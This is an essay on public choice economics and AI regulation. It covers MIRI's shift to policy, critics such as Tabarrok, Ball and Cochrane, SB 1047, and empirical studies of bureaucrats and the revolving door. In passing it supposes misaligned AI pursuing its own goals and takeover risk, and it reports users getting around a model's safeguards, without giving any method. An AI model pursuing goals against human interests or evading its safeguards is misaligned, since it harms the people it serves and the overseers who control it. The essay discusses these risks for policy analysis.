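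According to MIRI (2025), the institute now does only a small amount of technical safety research. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025. That year, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking. MIRI has an obvious interest in reporting this to its donors, but it also says it doesn't yet know how much will turn into action.

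The signs since then are mixed. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter from June, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on the danger of AI on April 30. Sanders said the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat". Senators had taken notes on the threat two and a half years earlier. In June Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. By the autumn, according to MIRI, several AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees were calling for a possible industry-wide slowdown.

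### Five people and a phone

Grace returned to the subject in April 2026 with a much shorter argument, *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace 2026). She names four people who run leading AI companies and have said that AI is very dangerous: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. She asks what would stop them from agreeing to pause together. They would also need the leader of China, and she asks whether the problem there is that none of them has his phone number, that he won't talk to them, or that they have nothing he wants. She considers them some of the most capable people in the world, including a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy, and doesn't feel they are bringing their "A game".

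Olson's theory gives her some support, since he expected small groups to organize more easily than large ones, and five people is a very small group. But she may be wrong about which people are necessary. That same month, Yudkowsky argued that if Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and that if Google's founders stopped its AI research, the researchers would leave for other companies. The four men would need the cooperation of their investors and staff, and a way to stop another company from buying the chips they no longer wanted. They would probably also need permission from their governments, since competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product.

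Grace's questions are still useful, because people often say that coordination is impossible without saying which step would fail. If the hard part is replacement, the companies need a law that also binds their competitors. If it is verification, they need inspectors. A government could help with either problem.

### What had changed

MIRI's record suggests that it needed both of its reasons to turn to policy. Losing hope in its research wasn't enough, since it announced in December 2020 that the research had failed but didn't adopt policy as a goal until 2023, after the public had started to take notice. Hope for politics might not have been enough either. In the discussion under MIRI's update, a commenter who defended the new strategy wrote that without the belief that nobody would solve the technical problem in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Another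 commenter, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since 2011, wrote that back then they had mainly disagreed over MIRI's confidence that it could quickly solve both AI and its safety.

The dates don't separate the two causes perfectly, because the new AI systems that made MIRI more pessimistic about research also got the public's attention.

MIRI's view of government changed in a fairly narrow way. It says that policymakers were willing to listen and reacted sensibly. It doesn't say it discovered that officials are less selfish than it had thought, or that regulators resist lobbying better. In 2001 Yudkowsky allowed that somebody might be able to teach Congress about AI, but he wanted to see it happen before he relied on it. By 2023 he had seen some of this happen, so he could change his plans without changing his theory of why governments fail.

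What people wanted from governments had also changed. Officials need to understand much less to enforce a halt than to write rules for building a safe AI, so people who doubted that officials could write such rules could ask for a halt without contradicting themselves.

Pessimism about technical work doesn't settle whether policy work is worthwhile. A reply to *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* points out that someone could think disaster likely and still expect government to make things worse, while someone less worried could want government to end the race. The answer depends on whether officials would come to understand the problem and be more careful than the companies. This is Buchanan's comparison between two imperfect arrangements, which neither MIRI nor Grace makes in any detail.

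It is harder to say whether MIRI should have started policy work earlier. Politicians paid attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a campaign in 2013 might only have earned MIRI a reputation for crankiness. But MIRI could have prepared proposals before politicians were interested. At the end of 2025, it wrote that its governance team was "only just beginning" to work on specifics, such as what laws a country would need in order to check how its chips are used. It wanted to have proposals ready for politicians, whose interest was growing by the day. Hibbard had suggested controls of that kind on Yudkowsky's mailing list in 2003.

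## The case that public choice still counts against AI regulation

When politicians became interested in AI, some writers influenced by public choice economics began to worry about what those politicians would do. Most of these skeptics accept that AI could be dangerous, and several expect it to become extremely powerful. But they think laws meant to make AI safer will probably serve other purposes, and might even make a catastrophe more likely.

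### Harm abroad and after the next election

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) considers the dangers of misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI acts against human interests by itself.

He expects governments to make some reasonable rules against misuse and many costly ones. He blames small, well-organized groups that want protection at everyone else's expense. He also blames omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. When the Senate discussed AI in 2023, one senator asked about royalties for local news media and another asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. A third quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

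Tabarrok thinks governments have little reason to act on misalignment, because most of the harm from human extinction would fall outside any one country's borders and after its current leaders have left office. He points out that governments already run up debts for future generations to pay and do too little about climate change.

The point about borders is weaker than it looks because, as Yudkowsky had noticed years earlier, officials need a world to live in too. The point about time is stronger, since an official with two years left in the job has little reason to prepare for a disaster twenty years away. How much this matters depends on how soon the danger arrives. Seth Herd, replying to the post on LessWrong, added that few officials had yet understood the argument about extinction, and that some might change their minds when they did, because they have children and grandchildren.

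Tabarrok also expects governments to exempt themselves from AI regulation. They regulated nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated, while they raced each other to build nuclear weapons. He thinks government control would slow AI overall but favor its most dystopian uses, such as autonomous weapons, propaganda and predictive policing. One reader asked how a lack of regulation would stop governments from working on AI. It wouldn't, so Tabarrok can blame the regulation of companies only for any additional military AI that results from it.

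Tabarrok's best evidence is the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law that makes federal agencies study a project's effects before they approve it. The law came out of the environmental movement of the 1970s, which he treats as an upper limit on what AI safety lobbying could achieve. He says the law now exempts some oil and gas projects but not solar or wind farms, and highways but not high-speed rail, so it hinders the replacement of fossil fuels. He expects an AI licensing law to work against its supporters' goals in the same way.

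People who want to slow AI down might welcome a law that obstructs projects that effectively. Katja Grace's argument for obstruction relied on similar cases. But a law that kept AI out of hospitals and exempted armies would be a bad outcome even for someone who wanted a halt. Legislators can also add exemptions years later, when the movement that won the law is no longer active.

### The argument on LessWrong

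The most popular reply to Tabarrok came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI. He was frustrated that the post didn't engage with the people it criticized. He wrote that Yudkowsky and others already knew that regulation often goes wrong, but thought that "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed".

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that supporters of AI regulation had thought much about regulatory capture. He hadn't seen papers or even blog posts on how it might make extinction more likely. He also disliked the argument that a bad option is worth trying because the others are worse. Borrowing from the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, he wrote that people who expect doom will probably lose if they are right, so they should avoid ruining things in case they are wrong. He thought the rules the most pessimistic people wanted had a significant chance of causing a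 catastrophe themselves, through totalitarian government or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe.

Kokotajlo answered that he had often raised capture with Ngo, had probably called it the most likely outcome, and had seriously wondered whether his own work was helping. But surgery often goes badly too, and it still makes sense for a patient who will probably die without it.

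The two men could agree completely about government and still disagree about regulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law has a 30 percent chance of halving the risk of extinction, a 20 percent chance of adding 10 percentage points to it, and otherwise has no effect. If the risk starts at 80 percent, the law reduces it by 10 points on average. If it starts at 10 percent, the law increases it by half a point on average. Someone with a low opinion of officials still needs some estimate of the danger from AI itself to judge whether regulation would help.

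Matthew Barnett, who put that danger at not much more than 10 percent, also made an argument about delay that did not depend on how officials behave. About 0.7 percent of the world's people die each year, and advanced AI might save some of them. He took 0.7 percent as the benefit a one-year pause would have to exceed. Kokotajlo accepted the figure for people who mostly care about those alive today, but thought a pause at the right moment would improve humanity's chances by at least ten percentage points. Barnett was skeptical of the explanations he had heard for how a pause would help.

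Public choice did affect which rules Kokotajlo wanted. He didn't favor more AI regulation in general. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to publish their reasons for believing that the systems have the intended goals. The most he wanted was a single United Nations project to build human-level AI. He would have welcomed a pause, partly because a simple ban is harder to capture than a complicated rule. He feared that the safety tests then under discussion would lead to a "selective pause" that spared the biggest companies, and said this was part of why he left OpenAI.

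Another reader, cousin_it, asked why anyone who thinks governments are too shortsighted would trust companies that care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies are better than governments at looking ahead. A farmer about to retire doesn't exhaust the soil in his last season, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas an elected politician has nothing to sell at the end of a term.

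This is a good answer about time, but it doesn't protect people who don't own shares in the farm. A company worth $1 trillion might have a project that will probably raise its value to $1.5 trillion but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. An investor who looks only at the money would approve the project, because it makes the company worth $1.35 trillion on average. The investors would die too, which gives them the same selfish reason for caution as officials have, but a race between companies can overcome that reason just as a race between countries can.

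Tabarrok acknowledges in the post that private incentives are "far from perfect" and that competition may push AI forward too fast. But he puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants government to improve those incentives. In a fair comparison, anyone who wants to leave the companies alone would bear the same burden.

### How a safety agency could end up protecting schools

Dean Ball has been a research fellow at George Mason's Mercatus Center and later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. Ball (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, explains how an agency with a sensible purpose could go wrong without anyone intending it. He was writing about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models, which the governor later vetoed. He makes two assumptions. Within 10 to 20 years, AI will threaten the livelihoods of groups with political power,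 such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and those groups will be able to put pressure on regulators. The story then runs as follows:

1. A state creates an agency to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI models, and gives it no other job.
2. The agency has little to do. If a terrorist uses AI to attack a water treatment plant, the FBI will take over. If nobody does, the staff put safety paperwork in a filing cabinet.
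3. The staff want to prove that they are useful, so they look for other risks.
4. Parents start to teach their children at home with AI, or choose private schools that AI has made cheaper. Public schools lose students and lay people off.
5. The teachers' union complains to legislators, who ask the agency whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and whether they will tell a child how to make a bomb. The agency knows these models, because the most capable general models are also the best teachers.
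6. The agency has no authority over education. But it does have the companies' safety certificates, and experts disagree about what counts as safe. It can find fault with a certificate, demand internal records and help bring a lawsuit.
7. Legislators reward the agency with more staff and wider powers.

The agency's staff behave like Niskanen's officials, and the union behaves like one of Olson's small groups. Everyone in the story can sincerely believe they are protecting children.

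Suppose five of the steps are uncertain and each has a 70 percent chance of happening if the previous ones do. The whole story then has about a 17 percent chance of coming true. But Ball invites readers to replace the teachers with any group they like, and if ten groups tried independently, at least one would succeed about 84 percent of the time. The real figure would be lower because all ten need the same idle agency and vague standard, both of which legislators can fix when they write the law. The version of the bill that Ball discussed would have let the agency decide, whenever it liked, to change how much computing power brought a modified model under its control. A legislature could leave that power out, though a later one could put it back.

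One reader shared Ball's fears but drew the opposite conclusion. If a scandal breaks out and no agency exists, politicians will pass a new law in a panic, with the same lobbyists present, and it will probably be broader than the one Ball opposed. A small agency might prevent this because politicians could point to it instead of passing a new law.

The teachers in the story could also skip the agency and ask legislators to ban AI teachers. Ball told Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that interest groups would capture a central AI regulator to protect jobs, and mentioned laws against AI therapy as an early sign. But therapists got those laws without a regulator of advanced models. The demand for protection exists with or without a safety agency, so the story is a better argument against vague powers than against having an agency.

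Ball has since changed some of these views. In 2024 he preferred rules about what people do with AI to rules about the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules about uses can be just as burdensome, and often much more so. They still object to regulating models by the computing power used to train them. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released about two weeks before the veto, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the few companies that spend the most on AI research. Ball told Wiblin that this spending is easy to check, because companies track it for tax purposes and would rather overstate it than understate it.

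This would spare startups and universities, which answers one common complaint about regulation. But the agency would then deal with only five or ten American companies, all of them rich and well informed. Stigler would have expected a group like that to organize easily.

### Rules that make disaster more likely

Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone may not care much about cheaper schools. In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn addresses that reader with four very short stories in which safety rules make extinction more likely.

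In one hypothetical case, a safety researcher named Alice has spent two months investigating a new model whose abilities worry her. Her manager tells her to stop, because the regulator won't approve the model until it gets better at recognizing people with facial tattoos and piercings. Congress wrote the rules before the latest techniques existed, and everyone knows they are out of date. 1a3orn expects real rules to misdirect safety work similarly, and cites the boards that review research on human subjects as an example.

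The company also looks bad in this story. The manager's boss had become impatient with Alice after three weeks and had grown more irritated since. Without the regulator, the company might well have ignored her and released the model. The rule takes up time she could have spent looking, but she was already under pressure to stop.

In another story, a small group asks for computing power to study how AI models work inside, which is harmless and useful for safety. The agency refuses, but it approves requests from the leading AI companies and military contractors, which have long dealt with the government and whose requests fit its forms. When one researcher protests that politicians created the agency to prevent extinction, a colleague replies that the researcher wouldn't make that mistake about an AI. He knows that an AI built for a purpose won't necessarily pursue it.

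In a third story, the government requires a license for powerful models. This eliminates the free models that anyone can download and study, so everyone has to buy from a few large companies, whose profits double. An article from the American Enterprise Institute also predicts that the cost of getting approval will favor established companies. It says economists were less surprised than most people when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023.

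1a3orn doesn't expect all four stories to happen, and some of them can't happen together. In the remaining story, the United States shuts down its AI companies completely and the research moves to countries that care less about safety. A bill that avoids one of these problems may run into another, so the stories are most useful as reminders to check whose time a rule takes up, who finds the forms easy, and who can still compete. 1a3orn offers them for that purpose and, echoing an old title of Yudkowsky's, says that debates about AI policy should not appear one-sided.

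### Waiting until the harm is known

The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, objects mainly to regulating too early. In a 2024 essay subtitled "Just Relax", he asked when regulators or experts had ever correctly predicted what a new technology would do to society. He wrote that most regulation comes "as we gain experience with a technology and its side effects". He uses the printing press as an example, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024). The press arguably led to the Reformation and a century of disastrous warfare, but nobody at the time predicted that. The church censored what it could, and Cochrane doubts that more censorship would have helped.

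He repeated the case on a Cato Institute podcast in the summer of 2026. Airplanes were dangerous at first, he said, but people fixed the problems as they found them, without a regulator telling Orville Wright how to set the flaps. He argued that anyone who wants a regulation should show that a market has failed, that the rule would correct the failure, and that government won't fail in turn. He also thinks that a government that has to approve chatbots in advance will censor them, and that its officials would begin by asking a model who really won the 2020 election. He said companies that ask for regulation would love to keep competitors out, because they have spent enormous sums on models that go out of date in about six months.

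Unlike many skeptics, Cochrane offers a definite alternative. In his conclusion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints, he recommends competition, the rule of law, and strong institutions that "detect and remedy problems as they occur". Fixing problems as they occur worked for aviation because each crash killed at most a few hundred people, and engineers could study the wreckage before the next one. It should also work for chatbots that give bad tax advice. It doesn't work for an accident that kills everyone who could learn from it. Even the printing press is an awkward example of this approach, since Europe adapted to it only after a century of war.

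Cochrane's question about market failure also has an answer. If an AI helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from the company responsible, as with factory smoke. He asked the question while attacking a statement that was mostly about jobs, and it is much harder to answer there.

Some skeptics would rely on courts to make companies pay for harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, recommends legal restraint partly because of regulatory capture, and Ball also favors liability for harms that nobody predicted. But a company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much too little reason to be careful. Ball told Wiblin that government is best suited to handling catastrophic risks, because markets, insurance and liability may not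 deal efficiently with very unlikely disasters.

A government can sometimes reduce such a risk without regulating AI at all. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, suggests asking where a risk attaches and whether a proposed rule is aimed at that point. For an engineered virus, one such point is the company that makes the DNA. In the White House, Ball worked on rules requiring these companies to check their customers and screen their orders. He admits that people can cheat. If companies screen every order above 50 units of DNA, someone can buy pieces of 49 from several companies and join them. He would therefore add monitoring for new diseases and faster vaccine production. These measures are a realistic alternative to an AI regulator for that kind of misuse, but they do much less about an AI that pursues its own goals.

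### Economists and skeptics in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the statement that annoyed Cochrane, came out on July 13 with the support of sixteen Nobel laureates. It called for urgent preparation for the economic effects of much more powerful AI, including "guardrails" to steer the technology. "You must be kidding," Cochrane wrote, as Axios reported. He couldn't see why policymakers should act before they had any idea what they were doing. But Tyler Cowen, the best-known blogger in George Mason's economics department, signed the statement, even though it was the kind of appeal one might have expected Masonomics to reject.

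Cowen still didn't support slowing AI down. The summary of his March essay for The Free Press, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", says that the government may be tempted to put brakes on AI but that America's enemies won't. This argument is about rivals, and it would apply just as well if American officials acted only in the public interest. Robin Hanson's June essay on excess regulation starts from a different premise, that governments adapt slowly.

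That same month the Trump administration banned Anthropic from offering its new model, Fable 5, to anyone who wasn't American, after learning that users had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it had to withdraw the model everywhere. Cowen wrote in The Free Press that such a move "could cripple AI progress in the U.S. and around the world". He disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

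Less than two weeks earlier, the president had signed an order that set up voluntary testing and said that nothing in it authorized mandatory licenses. Ball thought it had created a licensing system anyway. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. A Cato Institute post from July warned that a formal AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration would probably punish companies that politicians disliked.

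Ball agrees about the danger but favors a different remedy. In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), he points out that when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects a drug, it must explain why in writing, on grounds set by Congress, and the company can appeal. Anthropic had none of those protections. He wants Congress to pass a law that restrains both the industry and the government, though he doesn't want an FDA for AI. In 2024 he had warned that political pressure would sway an AI regulator. By 2026 he had seen politicians stop a model without a regulator, which made a law look better to him by comparison.

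Under Ball's plan, elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and competing private bodies under government oversight would work out how to test for it. He hopes this would keep politics out of technical judgments. Public choice economists should ask who pays the private bodies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies competed for the business of the banks whose products they rated, and gave high ratings to many bad mortgages. A company choosing an AI inspector would have the same reason as those banks to prefer a lenient one.

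The same scrutiny applies to the people giving advice. On June 18, Ball (2026) announced in *That Untravell'd World* that he would join OpenAI in July to lead a new team on AI policy. His new employer and the company Cowen advises both had much to gain from clearer limits on the government's power to block a model. These interests don't make either man wrong, but both would presumably want to know if a regulator had similar ones.

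## Whether officials behave as the theory says, in agencies and in AI lawmaking

Self-interest is hard to observe. If one official approves a patent to please a future employer and another approves it because the invention seems new, the records look the same, and neither official is likely to tell a researcher why. The more useful studies use situations in which selfish and sincere officials would act differently. Many focus on the size of agencies' budgets or the jobs officials take when they leave.

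### Bigger budgets

In a poll of the Public Choice Society, 65.9 percent of respondents still agreed with Niskanen's claim that officials maximize their budgets, though fewer than a third of those polled replied, according to Marginal Revolution's *What do public choice economists believe?* (2003). The post's author thought this was the biggest mistake among the answers, because Congress and the president monitor, reward and punish agencies. The author also recalled a talk in which Niskanen seemed to have moved away from the theory.

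Niskanen's model had failed a test two decades earlier. In the model, spending on a service rises when the service gets cheaper to provide. If the unit cost fell from $60 to $55, the bureau in the earlier example would produce 45 units instead of 40, and its budget would rise from $2,400 to $2,475. In *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies*, McGuire (1981) compared this prediction, and another about agencies' demand for workers, with existing research on government spending. He found support for neither. This counts against the extreme version of the model, in which legislators accept any offer that is better than having no bureau. But officials might still want bigger budgets and fail to get them.

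Legislators rarely face such a stark choice. Cornejo Rallo (2021), in *Controlando al “burócrata maximizador del presupuesto”*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Niskanen's book, reviews an objection by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal. They pointed out that what legislators will accept depends on what happens if they refuse, which is usually that the bureau keeps something like last year's budget. If the same bureau produced 15 units last year for $900, legislators got $1,275 of value and came out $375 ahead. They will reject any proposal that leaves them worse off than that, so the bureau can get at most $1,500, for 25 units. If last year's output was already efficient, at 20 units, the bureau can't get any increase.

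Cornejo Rallo also describes how Chile's budget law caps the number of people an agency employs and the amount it spends on them. But agency heads can still raise the pay grades of contract staff, which increases the wage bill in the long run. They may do this because staff associations press them to, because good people are leaving, or because they think the pay is unfair, so an agency's budget can grow even when its head gains nothing from it.

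To test Niskanen's model, researchers have to separate the claims that officials gain from larger budgets, that they ask for them, and that they get them. *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991), a collection of appraisals of the model, covers topics such as how officials vote, how public sector unions affect spending, and whether a theory built on American agencies fits Europe.

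Dolan (2002), in *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat?*, used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the spending preferences of the Senior Executive Service, the top career staff of US federal agencies, with those of the public. The executives favored higher spending more than the public did on only two of the 15 programs covered, the environment and foreign aid (Government Executive, 2002). On Social Security, 47 percent of the public wanted more spending, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted to spend less than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled. They thought public schools, which the department didn't run, deserved an increase more than those programs did.

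This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that senior officials want more of everything. But the public is a low standard for comparison because, as Dolan concedes, Americans complain about waste and then ask for more spending on particular programs. The executives also knew more about what the government was already spending. And answering a survey doesn't commit an official to anything. She can sincerely tell a researcher that the government spends enough and still ask for another 5 percent for her own office because her staff are overworked.

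Finnish studies give Niskanen's theory more support. Kiander and Venetoklis (2004), in *Spending Preferences of Public Sector Officials*, surveyed high-level ministry officials by mail and compared the spending these officials wanted for their own bureaus with what they wanted for others. They concluded that the theory was supported "in part".

Finnish local elections offer better evidence because they show what people did with power. In *Public employees as politicians*, Hyytinen, Meriläinen and colleagues (2017) looked at close races between candidates of the same party, where luck largely decided whether a municipal employee or someone else got the last seat. One more municipal employee on the council raised local spending by about 1 percent. The money went to the sector in which the new councilor worked.

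That looks like self-interest, though a nurse on the council may simply know what the clinic lacks. The researchers think public employees influence policy because they are better informed than other councilors, and they found no direct evidence of rent-seeking. But in *Public Employees as Politicians*, a summary for Political Science Now, they acknowledge that if these councilors are informed and benevolent, it is puzzling that their knowledge leads them to spend more on their own sector rather than less. The study can't show whether the extra 1 percent was worth spending.

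Officials can also be selfish without wanting a large budget. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather do interesting work in a small, elite agency close to the center of power than run a big one with thousands of staff and constant crises. Such an official might willingly hand the budget to a contractor. So Dolan's survey is evidence against Niskanen's theory of what officials want, but it doesn't show that they aren't self-interested.

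### The next job

Many officials go on to work for the people they used to regulate, often for much more money. They might do favors for these future employers while still in office. Two careful studies of this "revolving door" reached nearly opposite results.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. After two years an examiner makes roughly $75,000 to $104,000 at 2024 rates, while a new patent attorney can make as much as $160,000. Many examiners leave for law firms that file applications. Letters between an examiner and a firm carry both names on the cover page, so each knows who the other is. Supervisors must sign off on junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and mostly just approve them.

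The two economists linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to their future employers. An examiner who normally grants 60 out of 100 similar applications would grant about 68 to 71 if they came from a future employer.

A skeptic might say that examiners join firms whose work they already admire, or that good firms send in better applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann have several answers:

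- The office assigns applications to the examiners in each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners can't simply pick the easy ones.
- Examiners were also 6.2 to 11 percent more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as the one that hired them. These firms were plausible employers too.
- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and weaker in recessions.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, where they might have wanted to live. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such favoritism.
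- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers went on to receive 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, which suggests that the inventions were worse.

This study comes closer than any other to showing that officials trade favors for jobs, but it doesn't prove that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that a tacit understanding would produce the same evidence. They don't recommend banning such moves, because a ban might keep talented people from joining the office, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

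Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. These lawyers should have gone easy on defendants if they were currying favor, and been tough if they were showing off their skills.

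SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms were generally tough enforcers. The pattern was clearest among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Cases handled by lawyers who went to a firm at the 75th percentile for this specialization had 28 percent higher damages than cases handled by those who went to a firm at the median. They were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to include charges against the chief executive. Some outcomes were weaker when the lawyer worked in Washington or later joined a firm with many former SEC staff.

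The study covers only what happens after the SEC files a case. A lawyer could do a favor earlier by dropping the investigation, and the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged. An investigator at a watchdog group told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation. The toughest lawyers may also simply have been the most able, though deHaan and colleagues tried to adjust for ability.

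The two results seem compatible, because the employers wanted different things. Firms that defend clients in court need people who can build a strong case, and officials can best show that skill by winning cases. Firms that file patents may also want skill, but refusals annoy them directly, and hardly anyone else notices a generous approval. Officials in both studies respond to their career prospects, but whether the public suffers depends on what the next employer rewards and who can see the work.

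Private companies have the same problem. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a study of credit rating analysts who gave higher ratings to companies they later worked for, although the effect was modest. They also note that earlier research on bank examiners tended not to find capture. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a survey of such findings, concludes that the effect can vary by agency. It also raises the subtler worry that heads of SEC divisions may come to share the industry's culture without wanting anything from it.

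### What else officials care about

Researchers on "public service motivation" argue that some people care more than others about serving the public, and that those people are more likely to apply for government jobs. If so, Buchanan's assumption that people have the same motives in office as when shopping is slightly wrong, because government attracts a different mix of people.

*Why Are Bureaucrats More Left-Wing?* (Coyoli, Davies and colleagues, 2026) tests whether government jobs make people more left-wing or attract people who already are. Brazilian states and cities hire permanent teachers by exam, so the study could compare people who barely passed with people who barely failed. It covered 77,709 applicants and surveyed 8,038 of them. Teachers were 20 percentage points more likely than other Brazilians to support redistribution. But those who barely got the job were no further left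 than those who barely missed it, so the difference came entirely from who applied. Teachers did show self-interest, but only in wanting more money for education, not for the public sector as a whole, which matches the finding on Finnish councilors.

These are teachers' opinions rather than regulators' decisions, and people who sincerely want to serve the public can still be wrong about how to do it. The appeal of public service also seems weaker where patronage or corruption is common.

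For *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants* (2025), Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 senior Pakistani officials a budget to divide. Each official picked two of nine priorities, such as health care and education, and repeatedly split the money between them while the researchers changed how much of one an official had to give up to get more of the other. Most officials chose consistently, as if they were pursuing a stable goal. Some wanted to keep their two priorities in balance whatever the price, while others shifted everything to the cheaper one. So these officials do have policy aims, but the experiment didn't test whether they would put good policy ahead of their own careers, which is the conflict that worries public choice economists.

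Evidence on caution is more direct. *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?* (2024) asked more than 900 purchasing officials in Finland and Germany to choose between pairs of hypothetical contracts. The officials cared more about avoiding an unexpectedly high price than about getting a low one. Either fear of blame or an ordinary dislike of losses would explain this, though the officials reported having a good deal of freedom and hardly any outside incentives.

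The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a third explanation in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the Food and Drug Administration. He argues that agencies guard their reputations because a strong reputation makes companies obey and legislators defer. The FDA gained much of its standing when one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. That history gives the FDA good reason to fear approving another drug like thalidomide, but also reason to stand up to drug companies, which a captured agency wouldn't do.

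Delay can also damage an agency's reputation. In a 2002 study of 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000, Carpenter found that reviews were faster for drugs treating diseases with more media coverage and richer patient organizations. Olson would have expected organized patients to do better. Fear of blame also plays a role, but here it favors approval because these patients could draw attention to the harm caused by waiting.

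In *Egoistic Rationality and Public Choice* (1987), the economist John Quiggin argued that the evidence in important areas ran against public choice theory, and that people kept working on it for ideological reasons. He was writing three decades before the patent study, and his verdict now looks too harsh. Self-interest does sway officials in some jobs, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that it always does, or that it sways them all in the same direction.

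### Too much regulation or too little

Which way regulators err matters a great deal for AI. Fear of blame should make them too strict, while capture should usually make them too lenient with established companies. Some LessWrong writers use the first prediction to argue for regulating AI. They say that agencies may overregulate, and that this may be bad for housing or medicine, but that it would be welcome for a technology that might kill everyone.

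If strict rules deprive the public of $10 billion a year in useful AI products, and a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, the rules break even if they cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Anyone who takes the danger seriously therefore has reason to accept a lot of waste.

But ten billion dollars' worth of rules won't reduce the chance of a catastrophe if they target the wrong problem. Another LessWrong user replied that governments consistently regulate poorly rather than consistently overregulate, and predicted many rules about AI bias and almost none that would prevent a catastrophe.

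In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) give an example of what they call "regulatory mismatch". If a law covers only models above a certain size, a company might avoid the law by building several smaller models and combining their outputs. They also doubt that government has the people to do better, since fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs take government jobs.

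Relying on blame is also a problem because officials fear it most when people can picture the victims. The FDA had the example of thalidomide, but no one has yet died in an AI takeover, and if one killed everyone, no one would be left to blame the officials. An official who blocks a popular model, however, will quickly hear complaints from the company, its customers and senators who worry about China. Fear of blame may therefore make officials too lenient about the most extreme risks. It should make them strict about harms with identifiable victims, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself.

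So the LessWrong reply works best for a blunt rule that directly limits the dangerous activity, such as a cap on the computing power anyone may use for training. It also depends on officials applying the rule to military projects and on other countries doing something similar. It fails when officials regulate ordinary products strictly while the largest training runs go ahead.

### The American record

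An early test came in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 over the objections of OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them if the model caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

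This closely fits the theory of regulatory capture. But Newsom also argued that a law about the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who had no veto to defend, later made a similar point. The industry was also divided. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

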